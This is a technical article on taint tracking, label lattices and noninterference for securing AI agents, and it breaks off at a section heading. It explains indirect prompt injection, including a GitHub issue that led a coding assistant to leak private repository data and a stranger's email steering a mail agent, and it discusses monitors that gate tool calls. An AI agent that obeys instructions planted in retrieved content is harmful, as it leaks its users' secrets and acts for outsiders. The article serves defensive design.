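# Noninterference and Monotone Label Lattices for Taint Tracking in AI Agents

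## Why an agent's data needs labels

Taint tracking is a computer security technique for controlling what a program does with data that is secret or comes from an unreliable source. Ordinary program code attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along when the program copies or combines the data, and checks it before anything leaves the program. Security researchers now apply the technique to AI agents, which are language models that can act, for instance by sending email, querying a database or editing files. The labels form a lattice, a mathematical structure that determines which label a mixture of data receives. Labels propagate monotonically, which means that no ordinary step gives its output a less restricted label than any of its inputs had. Designers hope to use these properties to obtain some form of noninterference, a guarantee about what an outsider can learn from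 an agent or make it do.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer surrounds it with conventional software and gives it tools, which are functions that let it interact with the outside world. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information (such as by searching or reading a file), from execution tools, which change something (such as by sending an email or running a command).

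*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the loop that the surrounding program runs. The program keeps a conversation, a list of messages each marked with the role of its source: the developer's standing instructions (system), the person's request (user), the model's output (assistant) and the tools' results (tool). On every round, the program sends the model the whole list and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a plain answer, which ends the task, or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. After a request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

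Two details of this loop matter for security. First, the model can only request a tool call, which the application around it can execute or refuse. Second, the application joins all the messages into one string before each query, so the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's task and the text of a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

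Indirect prompt injection exploits that mixing. An attacker who has no access to the agent plants an instruction in material that the agent will probably retrieve, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. If the attack works, the agent obeys text that the user only wanted it to read. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that such attacks scale because one passage planted on a public page can affect every agent that loads the page, without the attacker having to pick a target.

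*Information-flow control*, a post by Microsoft engineers, describes an attack of this kind that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. A stranger opens an issue in a public GitHub repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted in a comment. A developer's assistant with access to both repositories handles the issue, and the private information becomes public.

### Ana's request and Dov's email

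The rest of the argument uses a smaller example. Ana works for a company and has an agent that can open her mailbox, query the customer database and send email. Dov, who does not work there, has emailed her about an account. Ana asks the agent to read Dov's email, look up the related customer record, and send a summary to her manager. If all goes well, the task takes three tool calls and four queries to the model. The model responds to the first three queries by requesting tool calls to read the email, look up the record and send the summary, and to the fourth by telling Ana that the task is complete. From the second query on, the conversation includes the text of Dov's email.

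A source is a place where data enters the agent, and a sink is a tool call through which data or an action leaves it. Ana's agent has two sources besides her own request, the mailbox and the database. Its obvious sink is the call that sends email. The database lookup is also a sink, because its search terms, which Dov's email will have suggested, leave the agent. This is mostly harmless with an internal database. Searching the public web is riskier because it may have effects that outsiders can observe, for example in a website's visitor statistics, as Costa and colleagues note.

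Two things can go wrong. The agent can leak secrets if details of the customer record reach Dov or anyone else who has no right to them. An outsider can also steer the agent if something in Dov's email determines who receives the summary, what it claims, or whether the agent calls a tool Ana didn't intend it to use.

The GitHub attack both steers the agent and leaks data, but each can happen alone. Microsoft gives the example of an employee, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who asks about the figures but is not yet entitled to see them. An agent with both emails in its conversation may answer Marco's question and leak the figures without any attack. An attacker can also steer an agent without causing a leak. Kim and colleagues list a form of attack in which the planted material contains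 no instructions, only bad data, such as a wrong bank account number that the agent later uses in a payment.

### Judging the text or tracing its origin

One way to defend Ana's agent is to inspect the text for signs of attack. Developers train the model to ignore instructions in tool results, and they also add classifiers, which are separate models that flag suspicious inputs or actions. The alternative is to ignore the wording and decide what a piece of text may influence by its provenance, meaning where it came from.

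Inspection has become much better. Anthropic tested models on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, built with the security firm Gray Swan and others. An attacker with fifteen attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the last figure comes from a vendor comparing its own models with a competitor's. Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). With two safeguards running, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder titled its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the article also mentions OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

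Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but even if an attacker drew scenarios at random from the same pool, it would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 2.3%. Persistent attackers also do better than the headline rates suggest. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 was configured to reason at length first, 0.56% of the attempts worked, and they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. Scanning the incoming content cut this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. But the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which real attackers can seldom do, and repeated attempts in the real world raise the risk of detection.

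Human attackers also succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

Training a model on more attacks does not reliably make it better at resisting them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained small models on attacks that two automated tools had collected. In three of four setups, the larger collection produced the weaker defence, apparently because it held thousands of rewordings of the same few tricks. The sample was small (19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40, in the main comparison). Filtering can also keep an agent from finishing its work. The same article describes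 a detection tool that discards any document it flags, along with the data the agent needed from it. Under one attack, the agent using that tool completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

However low these success rates fall, they are not a guarantee, because they are measured on a particular collection of attacks and an attacker can use others. A model also cannot always distinguish a legitimate order from an attack by the words alone. Suppose the sentence "send the full record to the address below" appears in the conversation. It is a legitimate order if Ana wrote it and an attack if Dov did. The role markers in the conversation help, but they too reach the model as tokens, other text can imitate them, and the model's response to the real ones is learned behaviour that can fail.

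*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) presents a theorem about systems that put trusted instructions and untrusted content in one token stream. If such a system tells the two apart only by their content and the model's internal computation, then some input has a non-zero probability of passing off untrusted text as a trusted instruction. The proof is a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it assumes that an attacker can cross any boundary a model has learned. The conclusion also doesn't hold for a filter that rejects every message, though such a filter would be useless. Designers need only the weaker claim that nobody can currently prove that a learned filter blocks all hostile text if it lets useful text through.

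Older software had the same problem. Many programs used to combine database commands and user-typed values in a single string, and attackers slipped commands in among the values. Keyword filters reduced the damage, but Bhattarai and Vu point out that the lasting fix was to send commands and values through separate channels, so that the database cannot treat any part of a value as a command.

Ana's agent can rely on a comparable fact, which is that the message came from an address outside the company. The program can record this before the model receives any of the email, and nothing Dov writes can change the record. Attackers can fake a sender's address, so a careful program treats mail as internal only after the mail system has authenticated it. The program distrusts a false account number as much as a planted command, even though the number contains no instruction for a classifier to recognise.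 However, it also distrusts everything else Dov writes, most of which is harmless, and much of the engineering in this field goes into keeping agents useful despite that.

### Labels, the monitor and the attacker

A label is a two-part tag on a piece of data. The confidentiality part records who may read the data, and the integrity part records who may have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, each part has two levels, and the higher level is more restricted. Secret is above public, and untrusted is above trusted. Dov's email is public and untrusted, while the customer record is secret and trusted. A summary that draws on both is secret and untrusted, because it takes the more restricted level in each part. Taint is the mark that an untrusted or secret source leaves in a label. Rewording does not remove taint, so the summary carries the taint from Dov's email even if it repeats none of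 his phrases.

The monitor is ordinary program code, outside the language model, that keeps the labels and allows or denies each tool call after the model requests it and before the program executes it. If the model asks to send the summary to Dov, the monitor denies the call because the summary is labeled secret and Dov is an outside recipient, however reasonable the accompanying text sounds. Ana's manager may read customer records, so if the summary is going to her manager, the verdict depends only on what the company allows untrusted text to influence. Costa and colleagues give the example of a typical rule that forbids the agent to email an external address once its conversation contains a stranger's message. With suitable rules, their own system, FIDES, stopped every injection attack in the benchmark they chose. Microsoft's version can also refer a call to a human to ask for an exception.

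A guarantee of this kind must specify what the attacker can do. In the usual threat model, set out by Costa and colleagues, the user's messages and the agent's configuration (the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions) are trustworthy. The attacker can tamper with anything that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see the exchange between the program and the model. In the example, Dov controls his own email and sees whatever arrives in his inbox.

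Trusting the model here means assuming only that no attacker has tampered with it. Its output is still untrusted. Bhattarai and Vu treat the model as an untrusted component that proposes actions, and for the same reason it should not set labels. If the model could mark Dov's email as trusted, Dov could write an email that induced it to do so. The model can also make mistakes without an attacker, and Microsoft's engineers advise designers to assume that a model's mistake can cause anything that a user's request can.

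These assumptions leave out some real attacks. Kim and colleagues describe instructions planted in the descriptions of third-party tools, which are trusted configuration under the usual threat model. They also describe hostile text inside the user's own input, as there would be if Ana pasted a paragraph of Dov's into her request. A builder who expects either attack also has to label the input that carries it.

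The ideal is noninterference, which means that changing the inputs an observer may not see changes nothing the observer sees. If the customer owed twice as much, everything Dov can observe would stay the same. The integrity version restricts influence in the other direction, so a different email from Dov would not change the protected actions of Ana's agent.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of these ideas are decades old. In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working on military computer systems at the research organisation MITRE, modelled secrecy with two rules: a process may not read data above its own level, and it may not write to a level below. A program that handles secrets therefore cannot copy them into a public file. A few years later Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity, so that less trustworthy data could not contaminate more trustworthy data. In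 1976 Dorothy Denning gave such policies a common mathematical form, the lattice, and shifted attention from who opens which file to where information flows as a program computes. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference, which defines security by what an observer can see instead of by access rules. In the programs Denning studied, an analyst can follow each assignment from one variable to the next. But nobody can reliably trace which words of Dov's email shaped which words of the agent's summary, so a monitor has to assume that any word of the email may have shaped any word of the summary.

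## Building the lattice of labels

A monitor that makes worst-case assumptions about all mixed data needs a rule for labelling it. When Ana's agent writes a summary from Dov's email and the customer record, the monitor must combine their two labels into one. The rule must be monotone, and its result should not depend on which item the agent fetched first. A designer gets both properties by ordering the labels suitably and always combining them in the same way.

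### Order and join

The notation x ⊑ y, read "x may flow to y", means that data with label x may move to a place with label y. The relation is a partial order if every label may flow to itself, if x ⊑ y and y ⊑ z imply x ⊑ z, and if x ⊑ y and y ⊑ x imply that x and y are the same label. The order is partial because some labels may be incomparable, which means data cannot flow between them in either direction.

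An upper bound of x and y is any label to which both may flow. The join, x ⊔ y, is the least upper bound, the one that may flow to every other upper bound. It is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both x and y. In a lattice, every pair of labels has a join and also a meet, the greatest lower bound, which is the highest label that may flow to both. Every label may flow to the top label, ⊤, and the bottom label, ⊥, may flow to every label.

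Each part of the simplest labels has two levels, which already form a small lattice. Since public ⊑ secret, public ⊔ secret = secret, and since trusted ⊑ untrusted, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the default rule for agents: if data z derives from x and y, its label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). This rule is monotone because ℓ(x) ⊑ ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). Joins also give the same result in any order and grouping, and since ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(x) = ℓ(x), an agent that reads the same email ten times ends up with the same label as one that reads it once.

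### Denning's argument for a lattice

Denning argued in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that any reasonable flow policy leads to a lattice. She started with a set of security classes (her term for labels), a relation that specifies which class may flow to which, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. Her main requirement was that a policy that permits a flow must also permit every flow that follows from it. She then derived the properties of a lattice from very small programs.

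The statement `a := a` changes nothing, so every class must be able to flow to itself. The program `b := a; c := b` copies `a` into `c` in two steps. Forbidding the direct copy `c := a` while permitting both steps would achieve nothing, so the can-flow relation must be transitive. If two classes can flow to each other, anything in one can move to the other, and the designer can merge them. These three properties make the relation a partial order. Any practical system has finitely many classes, and the designer can add a bottom class for constants written into a program, since they can safely flow anywhere.

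The operator ⊕ must then give the least upper bound, or join, of two classes. When b is zero, c := a + b does the same as c := a, so it would be inconsistent to permit the sum and forbid the copy. A and B must therefore both be able to flow to A ⊕ B. If A and B may each flow to some class C, a program can copy a into c1 and b into c2, both of class C, and store their product in c, also of class C. The result contains information from both a and b, so A ⊕ B must be able to flow to C. This holds for every upper bound C, so A ⊕ B is the join. The top of the lattice is then the join of all classes, and the meet of two classes is the join of all classes that may flow to both.

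The step about class C is the easiest to dispute, because it excludes policies under which two facts are harmless separately but sensitive together. A company might let a contractor see customers' names or a list of debts, but not a list that matches them, and it would have to enforce that rule outside the lattice. Transitivity also has exceptions. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a policy that lets secrets flow to a sanitising process, and from there to the public, but never directly to the public. Designers usually treat such cases as exceptions to the lattice.

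Labels picked ad hoc may include a pair with no join. Sandhu gives an example with four labels, which could stand for {salary}, {medical}, {salary, medical, education} and {salary, medical, legal}. A document that mixes salary and medical data could take either of the larger labels, but neither may flow to the other, so neither is the least and the monitor would have to choose arbitrarily. Adding the label {salary, medical} gives the pair a join.

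Denning, Denning and Graham (1976), in *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies*, proved that a repair of this kind always exists if the policy is finite, reflexive and transitive. Their method replaces each class with the set of all classes that may flow into it, and orders these sets by inclusion. Classes that may flow to one another receive the same set and merge. The designer then adds an empty set, a full set and any other sets needed to give every pair a join. In their example, ten classes become eight sets, and four additions bring the total to twelve. The policy permits the same flows among the original ten classes as before.

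Costa and colleagues note that their system uses only joins, so an agent's monitor needs only a join semi-lattice, a partial order in which every pair of elements has a join, rather than a full lattice. Joins are enough because propagation only has to label mixtures. Meets are useful when one item goes to several destinations, because the item may flow to all of them exactly when its label may flow to the meet of their labels, but a monitor can check each destination separately instead. Dropping the requirement for meets makes little difference, since a finite join semi-lattice with a bottom already has them, by Denning's construction.

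### Why integrity runs opposite to secrecy

Secrets must not reach readers without clearance, and low-trust data must not reach high-trust decisions. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) gives an example in which a single level cannot enforce both rules. Many ordinary programs use a database of interstate transport routes, and military logistics depend on it in an emergency. Everyone should therefore be able to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it. A high secrecy level would prevent ordinary programs from reading the database, and a low one would let them alter it. Biba gave such data a separate integrity level, based on the damage that sabotage, rather than disclosure, could cause.

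Biba put high integrity at the top and let data flow downwards, the reverse of the rule for secrets. Under one of his policies, the low-water mark, a program that reads an object takes the lower of its own integrity level and the object's. A high-integrity program that has read a low-integrity file can therefore no longer modify high-integrity data.

Sandhu points out that putting high integrity at the top of the lattice is only a convention. If a designer reverses Biba's order, untrusted data sits above trusted data, the minimum becomes a join, and restrictions increase upwards in both the secrecy and integrity parts of the label. The two parts must still be separate. If a single scale from low to high measured both secrecy and trustworthiness, the secrecy rule would allow only upward flows and the integrity rule only downward ones, so no data could move between levels.

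### Readers, writers and pairs of labels

Two levels are too coarse for Ana's company, where her manager, Ben, may read the customer record but the warehouse staff may not. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that are sets of people. A confidentiality label can list the authorised readers. The join of two such labels is their intersection, because a person may read combined data only if they may read all of its sources. The order is reverse inclusion, so data labelled with one set of readers may flow to any subset of it. The bottom label is the set of all users, and the top label is the empty set, which means nobody may read the data.

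For integrity, the label lists the people who may have written the data, and the join is union. If Dov wrote the email and Ana and Ben maintain the record, the label on a summary of both lists all three. The order is ordinary inclusion, with the empty set at the bottom and the set of everyone at the top. A company can reduce writer sets to two levels, trusted if the set contains only staff and untrusted otherwise. A union contains only staff exactly when both of its parts do, so the monitor gets the same result whether it reduces the labels before or after joining them.

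The number of possible sets doubles with each additional person and passes a million at twenty people. This growth is not a problem because the monitor computes each intersection or union as needed and never lists the whole lattice. In practice, few of the possible labels occur. Sandhu cites a lattice based on military practice, with four secrecy levels and eight project categories, in which only 21 of 1,024 possible labels were in use.

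A full label is a pair (i, c), where i is the integrity part and c is the confidentiality part. One label may flow to another, written (i, c) ⊑ (i′, c′), exactly when i ⊑ i′ and c ⊑ c′. With two levels in each part, this gives a lattice of four labels. The bottom is (trusted, public) and the top is (untrusted, secret). The other two labels, (untrusted, public) for a stranger's web page and (trusted, secret) for a payroll file, lie between them and are incomparable.

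The join works component by component:

(i, c) ⊔ (i′, c′) = (i ⊔ i′, c ⊔ c′)

The pair on the right is an upper bound because each of its parts is an upper bound for the corresponding parts of the two labels. Any other upper bound must have an integrity part at or above both i and i′, and so at or above i ⊔ i′. The same holds for confidentiality, so the pair is the least upper bound. Mixing the web page with the payroll file gives the label (untrusted, secret).

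Ana's summary works the same way with a reader set in the second part. Dov can read the email he wrote, Ana received it, and the company lets Ben read her customer mail. Only Ana and Ben may read the record. The monitor computes:

(untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}) ⊔ (trusted, {Ana, Ben})
= (untrusted ⊔ trusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov} ∩ {Ana, Ben})
= (untrusted, {Ana, Ben})

The email makes the summary untrusted, and the record removes Dov from the summary's readers. A rule that compares recipients with readers would let the summary go to Ben but not to Dov. Dov loses access even if the summary only repeats his own email, because the monitor cannot detect that.

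### Two conventions for the same join

Papers on agents disagree about which end of the order is up, which can cause serious mistakes when a builder combines ideas from several of them. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a system whose name stands for Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra, place the least restricted labels at the top. Their order has suspicious < trusted and puts smaller reader sets below larger ones, so they combine labels with a meet, written ∧. With "untrusted" in place of their "suspicious", the calculation for the summary becomes:

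(untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}) ∧ (trusted, {Ana, Ben})
= (min(untrusted, trusted), {Ana, Ben, Dov} ∩ {Ana, Ben})
= (untrusted, {Ana, Ben})

The result is the same, although labels move down the lattice as restrictions accumulate. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between queries, uses both conventions, taking the join of the confidentiality parts and the meet of the integrity parts.

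A builder who takes the order from one paper and the operation from another can mislabel data. In APPA's order, the join of the same two labels would be (trusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}), which would mark the summary as trustworthy and open it to Dov. A short test can catch this error by combining trusted with untrusted data and checking that the result is untrusted. A similar test should check that combining two reader sets never adds a reader.

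### Labelling data where it enters

Joins compute the labels of derived data, but a person or a program has to label the original sources. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys who does this in existing designs. Two of them, CaMeL and PFI, leave the labelling to end users. The survey calls it a strong assumption that users can say which tools or agents deserve trust. A company's administrators are better placed to label its mailbox and database, because they know who can write to each.

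In Costa and colleagues' design, tools label their results, while the developer's instructions and the user's messages are trusted and public by default. The public default is risky if users include confidential facts in their messages. If Ana mentions a customer's debt in hers, the agent would be allowed to repeat the figure to anyone. The design permits other labels for such messages, and a company whose staff discuss customers with their agents should use them.

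The builder also has to choose how finely to label. A tool usually returns structured data, such as a list of emails that each have a sender, a subject and a body. Costa and colleagues let a tool attach a label to any node of this structure, and the label covers everything below it. With a single label for the whole list, one message from Dov would make Ben's messages untrusted as well. Labels on individual fields also help when a single record mixes sources, such as an account balance entered by staff and a comment typed by the customer.

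Fine labels are easy to maintain only while ordinary code handles the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists granularity among the open challenges, because a language model processes its context as one stream of tokens that may blend several sources. Separate labels for Ben's email and Dov's email therefore help only if the agent can keep the contents of the two emails separate.

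Evidence of origin has to come from outside the model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier defence that instructed a model to check whether a message came from a person's "authenticated account". The model had to judge this from the conversation, with no cryptographic or system-level check. Their system, FlowSeal, labels the ownership of sensitive records according to where the data came from, without relying on the model's judgement of what seems sensitive. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime layer for agents, ties labels to immutable source references. It also prevents the model from declaring in a tool call that a web address or file is trusted.

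Even a sound sender check establishes only who sent a message. If Ben forwards Dov's email to Ana, the mail system can correctly authenticate Ben, but Dov wrote most of the text. The writer set should be {Ben, Dov}. A monitor that trusts everything from an internal address would give the forwarded text a more trusted label than the original. When the mail system cannot separate quoted text from new text, the safe choice is to treat the whole message as untrusted.

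### Tools that arrive without labels

Many agents get their tools from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that MCP offers only minimal, optional annotations, so an agent cannot rely on getting labels. The paper proposes that tool providers label each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but on an open market they are only the seller's claims, and the paper suggests limiting agents to trusted vendors or requiring certification.

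A language model can also propose labels from a tool's description. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) explores this with a prompt that includes worked examples. One example marks the output of a note-reading tool as unfiltered because no trusted party has reviewed the notes. Another marks the output of a tool that turns on a camera as trusted because it only reports whether the operation succeeded. Generating labels this way could save an administrator a lot of typing. But a tool's description may be wrong, and a malicious provider could write one that misleads the model, so a person should approve the labels before the monitor relies on them.

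If no label is available, the simplest safe policy is to assume a restrictive one. Agent libOS treats any destination that matches no rule as untrusted and does not let it receive data above normal sensitivity. CaMeL and PFI likewise deny or distrust by default. The survey of labelling practices warns that such defaults reduce labelling work but cause silent over-blocking, in which an agent fails at harmless tasks because nobody labelled a tool.

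Kravchenko and colleagues instead keep "unknown" out of the order, because a missing label does not indicate a degree of trust between trusted and suspicious. Their system gives data a partial label made up of the label established so far and the set of sources whose labels are still missing. When the agent combines data, the system combines the established labels as usual and takes the union of the sets of sources with missing labels.

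Suppose Ana's agent converts the customer's balance with an exchange-rate tool that nobody has labelled. The summary then has the established label (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) and one unresolved source, the rate tool. The agent can keep editing the draft. If it tries to send the summary to Ben, the monitor must determine whether Ben may read the tool's output, so it calls a "cast", a function that an administrator has registered to determine the label of an unlabelled source. Each cast has a limit on how permissive a label it may return. If no suitable cast exists, or the cast fails, the check also fails and the monitor reports that the value is not established.

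Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any check that passes under this scheme would also have passed if every tool had carried a full label from the start. The proof assumes that every cast is sound, meaning it returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. A company can therefore introduce labels gradually, but someone still has to get each label right before a check depends on it.

### How one wrong label spreads

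A labelling mistake at a source carries over into everything the agent derives from it. If a developer connecting the customer database mistakes a customer's contacts for the authorised readers, the record's readers might become {Ana, Ben, Dov}, even though Dov isn't authorised. The summary gets the same readers, because intersecting identical sets removes nobody. If the agent then combines the summary with a price list that everyone may read, Dov remains a reader of the result. The monitor would let the agent send him the customer's details, and its log would contain only calls that complied with the policy.

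If x ⊑ x′, then x ⊔ y ⊑ x′ ⊔ y. So when a source's label is too low, every label derived from it is either correct or too low. Some are correct because another input supplies the missing restriction. For example, if the agent combines the mislabelled record with a file that only Ben may read, the result's label correctly excludes Dov. This makes the error hard to find, since a test that includes such a file will pass. A label that is too high makes the monitor refuse legitimate calls, which users are more likely to notice.

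In 1977, MITRE attached the corresponding condition to Biba's strict integrity policy, which protects only to the extent that somebody has assigned the levels properly. Kolluri and colleagues say that guarantees for agents similarly depend on appropriate labels and correct policies. A record of sources like the one in Agent libOS could help an administrator trace what came from a mislabelled database and correct those labels, but it would not let the administrator recall a message that has already reached Dov.

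## Stating what noninterference guarantees

Even when every label is correct, a company needs to know what a monitor that relies on them can guarantee. Goguen and Meseguer defined one such guarantee, noninterference, in 1982 for a computer that several groups of users share. One group does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands leaves everything the second group sees unchanged. Later definitions compare two runs that start from different data, which suits an agent better because its secrets are mostly in databases and mailboxes rather than in commands.

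### Comparing two runs

Choose a label n and imagine an observer who sees exactly the data whose labels may flow to n. Two inputs agree at n if every item with a label at or below n is the same in both. Everything else may differ in any way, including items whose labels are incomparable with n. A program P is noninterfering at n if inputs s and t that agree at n always lead to outputs that agree at n:

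s ≈ₙ t implies P(s) ≈ₙ P(t)

For Ana's agent, the input is her request and the contents of the mailbox and database, and the output is everything the agent sends or changes. Full noninterference requires the implication to hold for every n.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds on this definition in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. The paper treats any two hidden values as equal to the observer, even if their labels differ. The observer must therefore learn nothing about a hidden value or its label.

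The choice of n determines whether the definition covers secrecy or integrity. For secrecy with two-level labels, n is (untrusted, public). Untrusted is the top of the integrity order, so the integrity part excludes nothing and the observer sees all public data. With reader sets, the label for Dov is (untrusted, {Dov}), and he sees the items whose readers include him. Suppose the customer owes 400 euros in one run and 900 in the other, while Dov's email and Ana's request stay the same. Noninterference requires Dov to receive the same messages in both runs.

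For integrity, n is (trusted, secret), so the observer sees all trusted data, whether or not it is secret. The two inputs may now differ only in untrusted items such as Dov's email. Any trusted outputs, such as payments that the company protects, must be the same whatever Dov writes. The summary is labeled untrusted, so it may change, and integrity noninterference does not guarantee that Ben gets an accurate one.

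Noninterference is harder to check than a rule such as "never email a competitor". A single log containing a forbidden message proves that the agent broke that rule, but no single log can prove a violation of noninterference. If a log shows that the agent sent Dov the customer's exact balance, this may not be a leak, because Dov may have quoted the figure in his own email and the agent might have repeated it whatever balance was on record. Conversely, "Ana will call you on Thursday" is a leak if the agent would have written "Monday" for a customer with a larger debt. To find out, an auditor needs a second run with a different balance. Theorists call a requirement on sets of runs, rather than on individual runs, a hyperproperty.

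The monitor sees only the current run, so it must enforce a stricter condition that it can check on one run. As a result, it will deny some calls that would have revealed nothing.

### Two rules for a verdict

Costa and colleagues give two rules for deciding on a tool call. The trust rule applies to consequential calls, meaning those whose effects the company wants to protect. It allows such a call only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. If ℓ_f is the label of the request to call tool f, and ℓ₁ to ℓₖ are the labels of the arguments, then the join

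ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₖ

must have "trusted" as its integrity part.

The reader rule applies to calls that send data. If R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set of readers in an argument's label, the monitor allows the call only if everyone in R is also in S. In the order for reader sets, this condition is written S ⊑ R. For an email, R is the list of recipients, and for a group chat, the list of participants.

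Ana's summary is labeled (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}), so the reader rule allows it to go to Ben but not to Dov. If the company counts every email as consequential, the trust rule denies even the call to Ben, because the summary is untrusted. In the ordinary agent loop, the request is untrusted too, because the model produced it after reading Dov's email.

The company can exempt mail between staff from the trust rule, which lets Ana's task succeed but also lets Dov influence what Ben reads. Costa and colleagues suggest a finer rule for messages that requires a trusted request and a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body. That rule helps only if the agent can decide to send the summary without Dov's words in its main conversation.

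Each rule limits the damage when the other is absent. With the reader rule alone, Dov can still steer the agent, but the agent cannot send him the record. With the trust rule alone, a secret can leave through a consequential call only when trusted data led to that call, so Costa and colleagues assume the disclosure was intentional. This assumption can fail because a model can misread an honest request. Microsoft (2026) has included FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

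### Equal labels, equal verdicts

We can state what these rules provide as a small lemma. For a tool with a fixed audience, let (x, λ) be a proposed call, where x is the request's content and λ is the list of its labels. If the monitor computes its verdict v from the labels alone, so that v(x, λ) = g(λ) for some function g, then any two contents x and x′ with the same labels get the same verdict.

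The proof is one line: v(x, λ) = g(λ) = v(x′, λ).

The lemma is only that a function returns the same result for the same input, but a classifier provides no comparable guarantee. However Dov rewords his email, the verdict stays the same as long as the proposed calls carry the same labels. A builder can check that the verdict doesn't depend on the content by reading the code and confirming that the verdict function never receives it.

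The lemma is still weaker than noninterference. It compares verdicts on two proposals with equal labels, whereas noninterference compares everything an observer sees in two whole runs. The agent may make different proposals in the two runs, or the same proposal may carry different labels.

The agent's choice of whether to make a call can leak information. Suppose the agent has a public price list stored in a variable and sends it to Dov only if the customer's account is in good standing. The reader rule allows the call because the price list is public. In the other run, where the account is not in good standing, the agent never proposes the call, and Dov can infer from the missing message that something is wrong with the account. The monitor can prevent this by applying the reader rule to the label of the request as well as to the arguments. Because the model read the customer record before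 it made the request, the request's readers are only Ana and Ben, and the monitor denies any message to Dov, even a public one. Conventional programs can prevent the same leak with a program-counter label, which is the label of the data that decided which branch is running.

Labels can also depend on the path the agent takes. For example, a public file might contain the words "no dispute". If the customer record shows a dispute, the agent overwrites the file, which then takes the record's label. Otherwise, the file stays public. A later attempt to send the file to Dov succeeds only if it is still public, so Dov learns from its arrival that there is no dispute. The monitor's verdict is right for the file's label in both cases, but that label depends on the secret.

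The usual remedy, known as no-high-upgrade, is to refuse a write to a public destination whenever secret data determined that the write should happen. LLMbda applies this to conversations, so a program cannot add a message to a public conversation inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret. The two runs still differ, because the one with the dispute now stops and the other continues.

Testing a value's label can itself leak information. LLMbda has a test for whether a value's label may flow to a chosen policy label l. The test returns a labelled value, whose label is l joined with the program-counter label, never the label of the tested data. If the result took the data's label, testing whether Dov may read a secret would return a secret "no", and the program could not use that answer to choose a public action.

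Making every answer public would cause the opposite problem. Suppose that when the customer is in dispute, the agent adds to its draft a legal file that only Ana may read. The draft's readers are {Ana} if there is a dispute and {Ana, Ben} if there isn't. Dov may not read the draft in either case, but he could learn whether there is a dispute from a public answer to "may Ben read this?" Under LLMbda's rule, that answer has the label {Ben}, so Dov may not see it.

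The rule is safe when the program-counter label and the policy label are the same in both runs. An observer at level n can see the answer only if l ⊑ n. If the tested value is visible to this observer, it has the same label in both runs, so the answer is the same. If the value is hidden, its label cannot be at or below l, because everything at or below l is also at or below n and therefore visible. The answer is then "no" in both runs. Garby and colleagues note that an earlier design labelled the answer with the program-counter label alone, which is safe only in a lattice with two levels.

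The recipient's address is another problem because it is an argument, and its content affects the verdict. The reader rule needs the set R, and for email the monitor gets R by looking up who reads mail at the address. Ben's address and Dov's may have the same label but produce different verdicts, so the lemma's assumption fails. An attacker who can supply the address can choose which policy applies.

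The builder can restore the lemma by comparing only proposals with the same tool and address, and by controlling where the address comes from. For a consequential call, the address must be trusted, as it is when ordinary code takes it from Ana's request. The reader rule must also cover the address's label. Otherwise an agent could reveal the size of a debt by choosing which of two outside firms to write to. LLMbda covers the general case by tracking the data used to compute a policy label. A test adds that data's label to its answer. An assertion, which stops the program if the check fails, requires the data's label to be at or below the program-counter label.

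### Explicit and implicit flow

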